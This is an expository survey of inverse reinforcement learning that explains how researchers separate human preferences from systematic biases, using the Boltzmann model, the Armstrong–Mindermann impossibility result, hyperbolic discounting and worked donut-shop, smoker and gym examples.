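# Hand-specified, learned and derived models of human bias in inverse reinforcement learning

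## Inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of machine-learning methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how desirable it is, and a computer learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the computer starts with a record of someone's actions and must infer the reward function behind them. The person (or, very often, the simulated agent) whose actions are recorded is called the demonstrator.

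Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, that economists had been working on a very similar problem since the 1980s. Inferring reward functions from behaviour is appealing because they are often hard to write down. Chess has an obvious one, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody has an equally obvious formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

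To do better than a human demonstrator, or to help the demonstrator do better, a machine has to separate what the person wanted from the mistakes they made. Copying the behaviour directly is simpler and works for some purposes, but it copies the mistakes too. Separating the two is difficult mainly because people make the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly.

### Worlds, policies and planners

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. Most versions add a discount factor, γ, which gives less weight to later rewards. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), use the example of a car, where the states are its possible locations and orientations, the actions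 are the signals to its controls, and the transition function is the physics of how it moves. Researchers generally assume that they know every part of the process except the reward function, which they have to infer.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An observer can see a person's policy, at least in part, by counting what the person does. The reward function stays hidden, and so does the planner, which is whatever turns the one into the other. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write it as a function D:

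D(world, reward function) = policy

A perfectly rational planner returns the policy with the highest expected reward. Real planners differ from this ideal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the planner "encodes all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". Two people can want the same things but behave differently because one overrates their luck or forgets where the shop is.

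Inverse reinforcement learning inverts D. The observer has the world and some of the policy, and looks for a reward function that D would have turned into that policy. Since several usually fit, many methods keep a probability for each candidate and update it by Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, planner) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, meaning how plausible each reward function was before anyone saw the behaviour. The middle term depends on the planner, so an observer cannot compute it without assuming one. This assumed planner is the human model. The observer cannot infer it from behaviour alone, because for any reward function there is some planner that yields the observed behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

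### The Boltzmann model

The earliest methods looked for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin, but real demonstrations are too inconsistent for that. From 2007 onwards, researchers moved to a model in which people are more likely to choose better actions but do not always choose the best one. This is still the standard assumption, and it has several names, including Boltzmann rationality, noisy rationality and softmax choice.

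The model needs a score for each action that takes the future into account. Write Q(s, a) for the reward of taking action a in state s, plus the discounted reward that follows if every later choice is the best one:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here T is the transition function, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The Boltzmann model then sets

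P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

with the sum running over all the actions available in s. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes closer and closer to always taking the best action.

Suppose two actions have scores of 2 and 1. At β = 1, the better one has probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. Its probability is about 95% at β = 3 and 50% at β = 0. With two actions, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the gap between the scores, so only the gap between them matters.

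The same model can be used to infer preferences from choices. Suppose an observer takes β to be 1 and thinks it equally likely that option A is worth one unit more than option B and that B is worth one unit more than A. One choice of A raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 73%. Each choice of A multiplies the odds by e, so three in a row raise them to about 20 to 1, or 95%. If the observer doesn't know β, seeing the person pick A 73 times out of 100 shows only that β times the difference in value is about 1. The person might have a small preference and choose carefully, or a larger one and choose carelessly.

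*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) lists uses of the formula across psychology, economics and AI, and offers a reason for it. If we know only that people's choices come, on average, within some distance of the best available, the Boltzmann distribution adds the fewest further assumptions. The formula can also be derived from a penalty on thinking. Economists attribute the apparent randomness to considerations that the person can see but the observer cannot, so in their interpretation nobody is making a mistake. The model can also predict well. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied a version of it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, by Rawat and Rust's account, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing.

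### Why noise cannot stand in for systematic error

It is harder to infer what people want from their behaviour when they make the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in *Adult Smoking Cessation* (2024) that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit, about half tried, and 8.8% succeeded. Some may have said they wanted to quit because they thought it was the expected answer, but the attempts are stronger evidence of a wish to quit.

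Suppose the smoker chooses each day between smoking and abstaining, and really values abstaining more. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of smoking on a given day is then at most one half, whatever the value of β, so the probability of smoking on 365 days in a row is at most about 1 in 10¹¹⁰. If smoking were instead worth 5 units more than abstaining, and β were 1, that probability would be around 9%. An observer who sees a full year of smoking and applies Bayes' rule with this model therefore becomes practically certain that the smoker prefers to smoke, and a second year of the same behaviour only strengthens the error.

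The Boltzmann model wrongly assumes that a person's errors are independent of each other, when people often repeat the same error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but the person takes A for four days. If the reward function is known and fixed, the model still confidently predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats the first four days as carrying no information about the fifth. In inverse reinforcement learning the reward function is not fixed, so the repeated choice of A can change the observer's estimate of it. A lower β can explain some of the deviation, but even β = 0 only makes the choices uniformly random, so the observer attributes the rest to the reward.

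A model of random noise also can't represent a tendency to err in one direction. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Anyone who knows about the planning fallacy (people underestimate how long their own tasks will take) can guess that the student wanted to finish sooner. A model that assumes only random error can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

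The same objection applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots using a reward function fitted to people's choices between two answers. The fitting usually also assumes a single fixed β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises this practice for treating every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform noise, and proposes lowering β where bias is likely, so that those choices count for less.

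### The donut shop and the café

A small example from Evans and colleagues is useful for comparing human models because different models lead to different conclusions about it. A person sets out to find something to eat in a neighbourhood laid out as a grid. Using illustrative distances, suppose one donut shop is 2 steps away and a vegetarian café is 5 steps away in another direction. A second donut shop, identical to the first, is on the way to the café, 3 steps from the start. The person knows all this. They head for the café, but when they reach the second donut shop, 2 steps before the café, they go in and eat there.

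This behaviour makes little sense whatever the person prefers, because someone who wanted donuts should have gone to the nearer shop and someone who wanted the café should have kept walking.

A standard Boltzmann model can explain the person's odd behaviour only as noise, so it favours the explanation that requires less noise. Suppose every step reduces the reward by the same small amount. If the person wanted donuts, they wasted one step by walking 3 instead of 2. If the café was the better destination from the start, its meal had to be worth more than the 3 extra steps needed to get there, so stopping 2 steps short gave up more than one step's worth of value. Wanting donuts requires less noise, so the model infers that the person likes donuts and treats the walk past the nearer shop as noise. An assistant built on that inference would direct the person to the nearer donut shop next time,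 which they may not want at all.

### Three ways of modelling the error

One approach is to write a specific bias into the planner, which gives a hand-specified model. Evans and colleagues, for example, use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward at delay d by 1 + kd and can reverse a person's preferences as a reward gets closer. The observer then infers the reward function together with k, the strength of the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows how to model many biases this way by changing one part of the equation for Q at a time. Changing the transition function gives optimism or an illusion of control, distorting the reward gives loss aversion, and ignoring rewards beyond a certain horizon gives myopia. The researcher has to know which biases to include.

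With a learned model, the researcher does not have to specify the demonstrator's bias by hand. Shah and colleagues represent the planner as a neural network that takes a world and a reward function as input and outputs a policy. They adjust the network until its policies match the demonstrator's. They can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the network reproduces behaviour whose purpose is unknown. However, the demonstrator's behaviour alone is not enough to separate the planner from the reward function, so the researcher must either have some tasks in which the reward function is already known or assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

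Derived models assume that people have limited time, attention and memory, and do about as well as those limits allow. People's errors then follow from the limits. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this general programme, called resource rationality, as a possible source of priors over human planners, but judge it extremely difficult to carry out in practice. In one version that Rawat and Rust describe, the person first decides how much to find out about the situation, weighing the effort of looking against the reward at stake, and then acts on an imperfect impression. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also works from limits on attention. Under such a model, the person who walked to the second donut shop might simply not have noticed the nearer one, in which case they wanted donuts after all. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work so far on inferring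 the rewards of people whose rationality is bounded in this way.

### Measuring success

Experiments in this field report success in different units, and a method can do well in one and badly in another.

The share of attainable reward is the most practical of them. It is the true reward collected by a perfect plan for the inferred reward function, divided by the most true reward any plan could collect. In the donut example, suppose the café meal has a true reward of 10, a donut has a true reward of 6, and each step subtracts 1. The best plan is to walk to the café, for a net reward of 5. A system that has inferred a liking for donuts goes to the nearer shop and nets 4, so its share is 80%. Errors in the inferred reward function don't affect the share if they leave the plan unchanged. In the grid worlds of Shah and colleagues, finding the single best location is enough for a near-perfect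 score, however wrong the inferred rewards are elsewhere. The share can also fall below zero if the plan runs into penalties.

Log loss on the true reward measures how strongly an observer believes in that reward, rather than the consequences of acting on the belief. Chan and colleagues define it as the average of −log P(true reward | behaviour), so it is zero when the observer is certain of the true reward and grows as the observer gives it less probability. Their small test worlds have 64 candidate reward functions, so an observer who spreads belief evenly over them has a log loss of log 64, or about 4.2. An observer who interprets the behaviour using a bad model of the human, and ends up giving the true reward a 1% probability, has a log loss of 4.6, which is worse than ignoring the behaviour.

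Both measures need the true reward function, which nobody knows for a real person. Chan and colleagues point out that asking people for it doesn't solve the problem, because their answers may also be biased. Like Shah and colleagues, they therefore use simulated demonstrators, whose rewards and biases the experimenter sets. This makes the scoring exact, but it doesn't show how closely the simulated errors resemble human ones.

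Testing how accurately a model predicts actions doesn't require knowing the person's true reward function, so it can be done with real people. The researcher fits a model to some behaviour and counts how often it predicts the next action correctly, preferably in a new environment; Shah and colleagues keep the rewards in place and move the walls. Even a good model can score modestly, because a state often has several equally good actions and the demonstrator takes only one. A model can also score highly while being wrong about what the person wants. If a smoker wishes to quit, a model with a strong taste for cigarettes in its reward function still predicts nearly every day correctly.

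## Why behaviour alone cannot tell a bias from a preference

Watching the smoker for longer would not settle what the smoker wants. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano (2015) imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because real observers have far less to work with, yet he considers it far from solved.

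This observer can already predict everything the person will do, so a more accurate model of the behaviour would not help. To tell which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, the observer needs a model of the person's errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the observer cannot infer this model from behaviour alone.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy and how the world works. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if the planner returns the observed policy when given that reward function. Their first theorem is that every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives.

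The smoker who wants to quit has two actions available each day. Here are four explanations of why this person smokes every day. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate pairs.

| Pair | Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Gives in to cravings, otherwise takes the better action | 0 | 1 |
| Indifferent | Always smokes, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
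| Maximiser | Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Minimiser | Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |

All four pairs predict the behaviour perfectly, but they imply very different actions for an assistant. Under the intended pair it should help the person quit, under the indifferent pair nothing it does matters, and under the maximiser pair it should buy more cigarettes. The minimiser pair also implies that it should help the person quit, but only by luck. A minimiser pair can fit everything a person does if its reward function assigns −1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. An assistant acting on that reward function would also try to stop the person from looking both ways before crossing the road.

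Acting cautiously doesn't guarantee the observer a small loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. In the smoking example, suppose rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The worst possible loss is then 2, from taking an action worth −1 when the other was worth 1. For an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, no strategy has a better worst case than tossing a coin between the actions, which risks an expected loss of 1.

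Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged, so nobody needs to know the scale. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch an optimal person in enough different environments. More environments don't necessarily resolve the ambiguity between bias and preference, because an observer can extend each degenerate pair to cover whatever the person does in them.

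### Why simplicity does not remove the bad explanations

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and a natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their argument has four steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy. A program for any fitting pair is therefore, with a short addition, a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
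2. A short addition to a program for the policy produces each of the degenerate pairs. All three are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Reversing the sign of every reward, and replacing the planner with one that reads every reward with its sign reversed, leaves the behaviour unchanged. This also takes only a short addition, so the exact opposite of the intended reward function is about as simple as the intended one.
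4. The intended pair contains information that the policy lacks, namely which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. It is therefore probably more complex than the degenerate pairs.

The first three steps depend on the programming language. The conclusion would be false in a language designed so that the single character 0 stands for the intended pair and everything else takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the conversions above add at most a small number of bits. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since picking the largest item from a list takes a few lines, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

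Measuring complexity by running time as well as program length doesn't help much. The maximiser pair's planner can run almost as fast as the policy if it can read the reward function's source code, because it then doesn't have to work out what the person would do separately for every available action. The indifferent pair never repeats this computation. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and requiring a simple planner doesn't rule out the other two pairs.

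The last step is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a full account of anchoring (the pull of irrelevant numbers on people's judgements) would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This suggests that the intended pair is complicated, but it doesn't show that something simpler produces the same behaviour, because the person's real wants and planning might be the shortest description of that behaviour. A similar argument would count against physics, where one could always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens.

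If that objection is right, the intended pair could be the simplest, but its opposite would still be almost as simple, because a program that picks the smallest number is about as long as one that picks the largest. A preference for short programs might favour one of the two pairs by a few bits, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the right one.

### What extra assumptions can rule out

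Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an informal version of the argument. In his introduction to it, Rohin Shah asks whether machine learning could find the biases and the reward function together, and answers, "Not without more assumptions." Several assumptions are available, and they exclude different pairs of biases and reward functions.

One assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This excludes the minimiser pair and, provided that the person is fairly competent, the opposite of the intended pair. Whether it excludes the indifferent pair depends on what competence means. If it means collecting nearly all the available reward, the indifferent pair passes, because no action is a mistake when every action is worth 0. The pair fails only if competence means having a planner that would do well under most reward functions. The maximiser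 pair passes under both definitions. Its planner's short-sightedness is no objection, because a planner that looks far ahead would choose the same actions for the same rewards. The maximiser pair attributes no mistakes to the person, so no other explanation makes them more competent, but it is wrong about the smoker.

Shah and colleagues use another assumption, that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Suppose someone runs two different errands in the same streets and takes two different routes. An indifferent planner ignores the reward function, so it would produce the same route both times, and the observer can exclude it. If the streets differ too, an indifferent planner could still fit the behaviour by storing a separate route for each map, though a preference for simple planners would count against it. The maximiser and minimiser pairs still fit in both cases, because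 the planner stays the same and only the reward function changes from task to task. Shah and colleagues note that an optimal person could still look like someone minimising the opposite of the true reward. They also call the assumption a strong one, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

The observer may also know the reward function in some tasks, perhaps because there is a prize. An indifferent planner is ruled out as soon as the person responds to a change in the prize, and a minimiser is ruled out because the person wins more than someone trying to lose would. A perfect maximiser is ruled out if the person makes mistakes in these tasks. If the person makes none, perfect maximising is the right planner, but a reward for "doing whatever this person did" remains a possible explanation in every new task. The observer must also assume that the person uses the same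 planner in every task, because otherwise the data would also fit a person who tries to win when there is a prize and tries to lose when there isn't. Shah and colleagues built one algorithm on known rewards and another on near-optimality, and claim only that the impossibility result doesn't obviously apply to either.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't provide. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people who judge each other's motives must share some of these assumptions.

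One such assumption would let the observer look at how a decision is made. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She might want the money and expect to win because her cards are good. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. The code would also rule out an indifferent planner, because either program works out who is likely to win before acting. But the observer would have to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

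Asking Alice what she wants is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, so Christiano's complete table of her behaviour already includes it. An observer who trusts the answer is assuming that she reports her wants accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say they value.

### What a known bias still leaves open

Suppose an observer somehow knows the planner exactly. Since only the gaps between scores matter in the Boltzmann model, adding the same amount to every score in a state has no visible effect. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number. Then the reward function

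r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

leads to exactly the same behaviour as r. This change is called potential shaping. In effect, the person receives a bonus for heading to a state and pays it back on leaving. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that, for an agent who chooses by this kind of softmax rule, every reward function that produces the same behaviour has this form. More data doesn't narrow the set, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out. The ambiguity is harmless while the environment and the discount factor stay the same, because every reward function in the set has the same best plan.

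Being unable to tell a bias from a preference becomes a problem when the observer wants to correct the person's discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. Going home at any point is worth 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward counts for half its value one step away and a third two steps away. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

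The person's behaviour depends on how they handle this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person predicts the reversal and never joins. So even a researcher who knows that someone discounts hyperbolically, and knows the value of k, still has to choose between three planners.

Suppose the researcher can watch the person forever and knows that the person is naive, with Boltzmann noise in their choices. Here are two reward functions for the gym. The first is Skalse and Abate's, and shifting the score in the final state gives the second.

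| | Joining | Exercising | After-effects | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Second reward function | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

At the gym, exercising scores −16 + 30/2 = −1 under the first reward function and 0 − 2/2 = −1 under the second. Before joining, a naive person expects to follow whichever later plan looks best at that moment, so joining scores 1 under both. The gaps between the options' scores are the same under both reward functions, so the person behaves the same way whatever the value of β. Without discounting, however, exercising and its after-effects are worth 14 under the first reward function and −2 under the second. An observer who knows the bias perfectly and has unlimited data therefore cannot tell whether this person should exercise.

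Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment whose episodes must end. For every reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour from the biased person but calls for a different plan under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor discounts a one-step delay exactly as much as the person does. In the gym example, that factor is γ = 1/2, and the best plan under it is also to go home. A weaker theorem covers any two discount functions, including myopic ones, that differ within the possible length of an episode, but it guarantees the problem only in some environments.

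These theorems apply to one environment at a time, regardless of how plausible the rival explanation is. Most people would reject the second reward function because they know that exercise usually hurts now and helps later, but they didn't learn that from the observed behaviour. Observing a new choice could also help. If the person could take or refuse the after-effects without exercising first, they would nearly always accept after-effects worth 30 and usually refuse ones worth −2. So a well-chosen experiment can sometimes remove the ambiguity when the planner is known, but this is not generally true when the planner is unknown.

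It can also be unclear which plan is correct, because exponential discounting is the only kind of discounting under which a person's preferences never reverse merely because time has passed. Under any other kind, the best plan may differ before and after the person joins the gym, and someone has to decide which plan counts as correct.

### How economists separate preferences from beliefs

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, their counterpart to inverse reinforcement learning. They want to infer a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what each action will lead to. With 10 states and 2 actions, they can get 10 independent numbers from behaviour, one choice probability per state. But Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns, 200 of which describe beliefs.

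Researchers usually avoid having to infer people's beliefs by assuming rational expectations, which means that those beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate the probabilities from what happened. But this assumption rules out overconfidence and the planning fallacy. Researchers often assume a discount factor as well. For the rewards, they may choose an "anchor" action in each state and assume that its reward is known. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, the researchers set the reward for giving up on the story to zero. With the other quantities fixed, one anchor per state is exactly enough to determine the remaining rewards.

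Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Their example is a trivial estimator that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This estimator always fits, and it is close to the maximiser pair because it assumes that people like doing whatever they do. Its predictions can fail when the environment changes, because two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another. A researcher who can run experiments can make use of this difference. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward function up to a constant, though this again assumes that the researcher has the right model of how the person chooses.

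Economists can also fix the rewards and solve for the beliefs. One study of professional tennis assumes that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, economists can infer what players believe about their chances from where they serve. The study attributes poor choices to distorted beliefs. This is the known-rewards assumption again, but it is easier to accept here than in the smoker's case, because almost nobody doubts that professionals want to win, while people disagree about what the smoker wants.

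### What each kind of model has to assume

A researcher who specifies a bias by hand has to decide that it is a bias rather than a preference. Giving in at the gym door could be a failure of will or a sensible change of mind, and the data are the same either way. Even with the right bias, the researcher in the gym example also needs some prior view of which rewards are plausible, or a well-chosen second environment.

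Learning a model of human bias still requires either known rewards in some tasks or an assumption that the human is competent. Training a larger network on more behaviour will improve its predictions but won't remove this requirement.

Derived models attribute a person's errors to limits on thinking, but the researcher still has to assume what the person is using that limited thinking to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann object that explaining biases as good use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. Christiano similarly argues that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which isn't what researchers hoped to learn by watching a person choose whether to smoke.

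## Building named biases into the model

Psychologists have already described many of the mistakes people make, so a researcher who specifies a bias by hand needs data only to estimate how strong it is. Evans and colleagues specified two kinds of error at once, hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs.

### Planning with hyperbolic discounting

A hyperbolic discounter's preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer, as in the gym example. To build a planner that behaves this way, Evans and colleagues give each action an expected utility that depends on d, the number of steps between now and the moment when the person imagines acting:

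EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(s, a, d))

The first term is the reward for the action, discounted for the delay d. The second term is the expected utility of what follows, with the delay increased by one step. This expectation covers both the next state s′ and the person's own next action a′, so planning includes predicting one's own behaviour. The second equation is the Boltzmann rule, and d is 0 whenever the person actually acts.

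The naive and sophisticated people in the gym example differ only in this forecast. A naive person assumes they will choose a′ using delay d + 1, while a sophisticated person assumes delay 0, the delay they will actually use.

In the donut example, the nearer donut shop is 2 steps from the start and the café 5, with the second donut shop 3 steps along the way. Suppose k = 1 and ignore the small cost of walking. At the start, a Naive person divides the café's reward by 6 and the nearest donut's by 3. They set out for the café only if

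café / 6 > donut / 3, so café > 2 × donut.

At the second donut shop, a donut is available immediately and the café is still 2 steps away. They go in only if

café / 3 < donut, so café < 3 × donut.

The café is therefore worth between 2 and 3 times as much as a donut. The standard Boltzmann model, applied to the same walk, assigns the donut the higher value. An assistant using the hyperbolic model would look for a route to the café that avoids donuts.

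A Sophisticated person with the same tastes would look for that route without help. Suppose it exists and takes 7 steps. The person takes it if café / 8 is more than donut / 3, so the café has to be worth at least about 2.7 donuts. Otherwise, they expect to give in on the direct route, so they go to the nearer donut shop to save a step.

The observer doesn't know k either, and the range of possible rewards depends on it:

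| k | Least the café can be worth, in donuts | Most it can be worth, in donuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 5 |

If k is 0.25 or less, no rewards produce this walk without noise. For any larger k, the café is worth more than a donut, so the observer can be more certain which meal the person prefers than how strongly they prefer it. Evans and colleagues assume the hyperbolic curve, although other researchers have derived it from noise in people's foresight.

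### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

The person might also be wrong about the neighbourhood. Evans and colleagues represent a belief as a probability distribution over possible states of the world, such as a 90% chance that a shop is open. The person updates this belief by Bayes' rule after seeing something relevant, and plans by averaging expected utility over the remaining possibilities.

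A complete description of the person then has five parts: the reward function, the initial beliefs, the type (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated), the discount rate k and the rationality parameter β. The observer infers them jointly:

P(reward, beliefs, type, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward, beliefs, type, k, β) × P(reward, beliefs, type, k, β)

Evans and colleagues assume the five parts are independent and give each a uniform prior over a limited range of values. They divide the continuous quantities into a grid and calculate the probability of the observed actions for every combination of values. The planner is a short program that calls itself to forecast the person's later choices, so adding another bias means changing a few lines.

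The joint posterior over beliefs and preferences shows which combinations explain the behaviour. Suppose someone takes the long way to a café, past a noodle shop that is closed. They may be avoiding a donut shop on the shorter route, or they may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. The walk is evidence that they like noodles if they were confident the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

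In another example, the observer sees a person eat donuts on two outings and take the long route to the café on one. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, which rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the café trip as noise, which makes its predictions of later choices vague.

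### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested these inferences by asking people to make the same ones. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the walk that ended in the second donut shop or the long route to the café, and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest in the first case and avoiding it highest in the second. However, they had already seen two outings that suggested a liking for the café, so this experiment tested how people explain a lapse more than how they infer a preference.

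In the second experiment, people wrote their own explanations, 31 for the donut walk and 40 for the long route, without being told whether the walker knew the neighbourhood. The model's three leading kinds of explanation for each walk matched people's. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both. For the donut walk, this meant that the walker didn't know the nearer shop was open, or liked the second shop better. Temptation ranked lower in the model because it explains a walk only when the rewards fall in a narrow range, like the 2 to 3 donuts above.

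In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three outings and judged which place the walker preferred. Evans and colleagues compare the 54% who chose the café with the model's 0.59. They report a margin of 7 percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. The usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a wider margin of about 14 points. The comparison is also between a share of people and a probability, which can differ even when people agree with the model. If all 50 people had been 59% confident that the walker preferred the café, and had named the likelier option, the café would have got 100%.

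Even perfect agreement with people's judgments would not show that the model is right, because the walker is a line on a map and has no true reward function to compare with the inferred one. Agreement shows that the model reproduces how people ordinarily explain each other's behavior, including any mistakes they share. If people attribute behavior to weakness of will too readily, a model that matches their judgments will contain the same error.

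That is still useful, because inference needs assumptions that behaviour can't supply, and people's shared understanding of one another is an obvious source of them. This understanding is probably most reliable for everyday decisions, such as where to have lunch. But Evans and colleagues want machines to help where human values are complex and choices may be far from optimal, and they list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

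### False beliefs about how things work

Some people plan sensibly but misunderstand their controls. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such a person as nearly optimal in an imaginary world, where actions have the effects that the person expects. They keep the Boltzmann model but replace the true transition function T with the person's own version, T̂:

Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

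V is a smooth version of the maximum. The researcher specifies the kind of error, a wrong T̂, and estimates T̂ from the data.

In the first stage, the observer watches the person attempt tasks whose rewards are known, and searches for the T̂ that makes the person's actions most probable, with a penalty for breaking the equation above. In the second, the observer holds T̂ fixed and infers the reward function in new tasks. The first stage needs more than one known task. If the person is always trying to reach the same square, the observer can explain any action by supposing that the person expects every button to lead there. That explanation is much harder to sustain when there are several targets. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting T̂ so that the person can only mistake one available action for another.

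Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a simulated person in a 7 × 7 grid whose direction keys were scrambled, so that the key they believed meant "left" might move them down. The standard method, which assumed that the person knew the controls, failed to learn the rewards. It recovered them accurately when it instead used T̂, the model of the person's beliefs about the controls learned in the first stage. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, and say that learning T̂ without known rewards is possible in principle but usually too difficult in practice.

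They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often. The fitted T̂ described a slower version of the game, as if the players underestimated how quickly things would happen. Software then used T̂ to work out where a player expected each action to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale.

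The game result is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence about what the players believed, because the assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help anyone with ordinary human reflexes. Reddy and colleagues mention that people who know the true physics may still plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to reason about. The study also didn't test whether the method could recover a human player's reward function.

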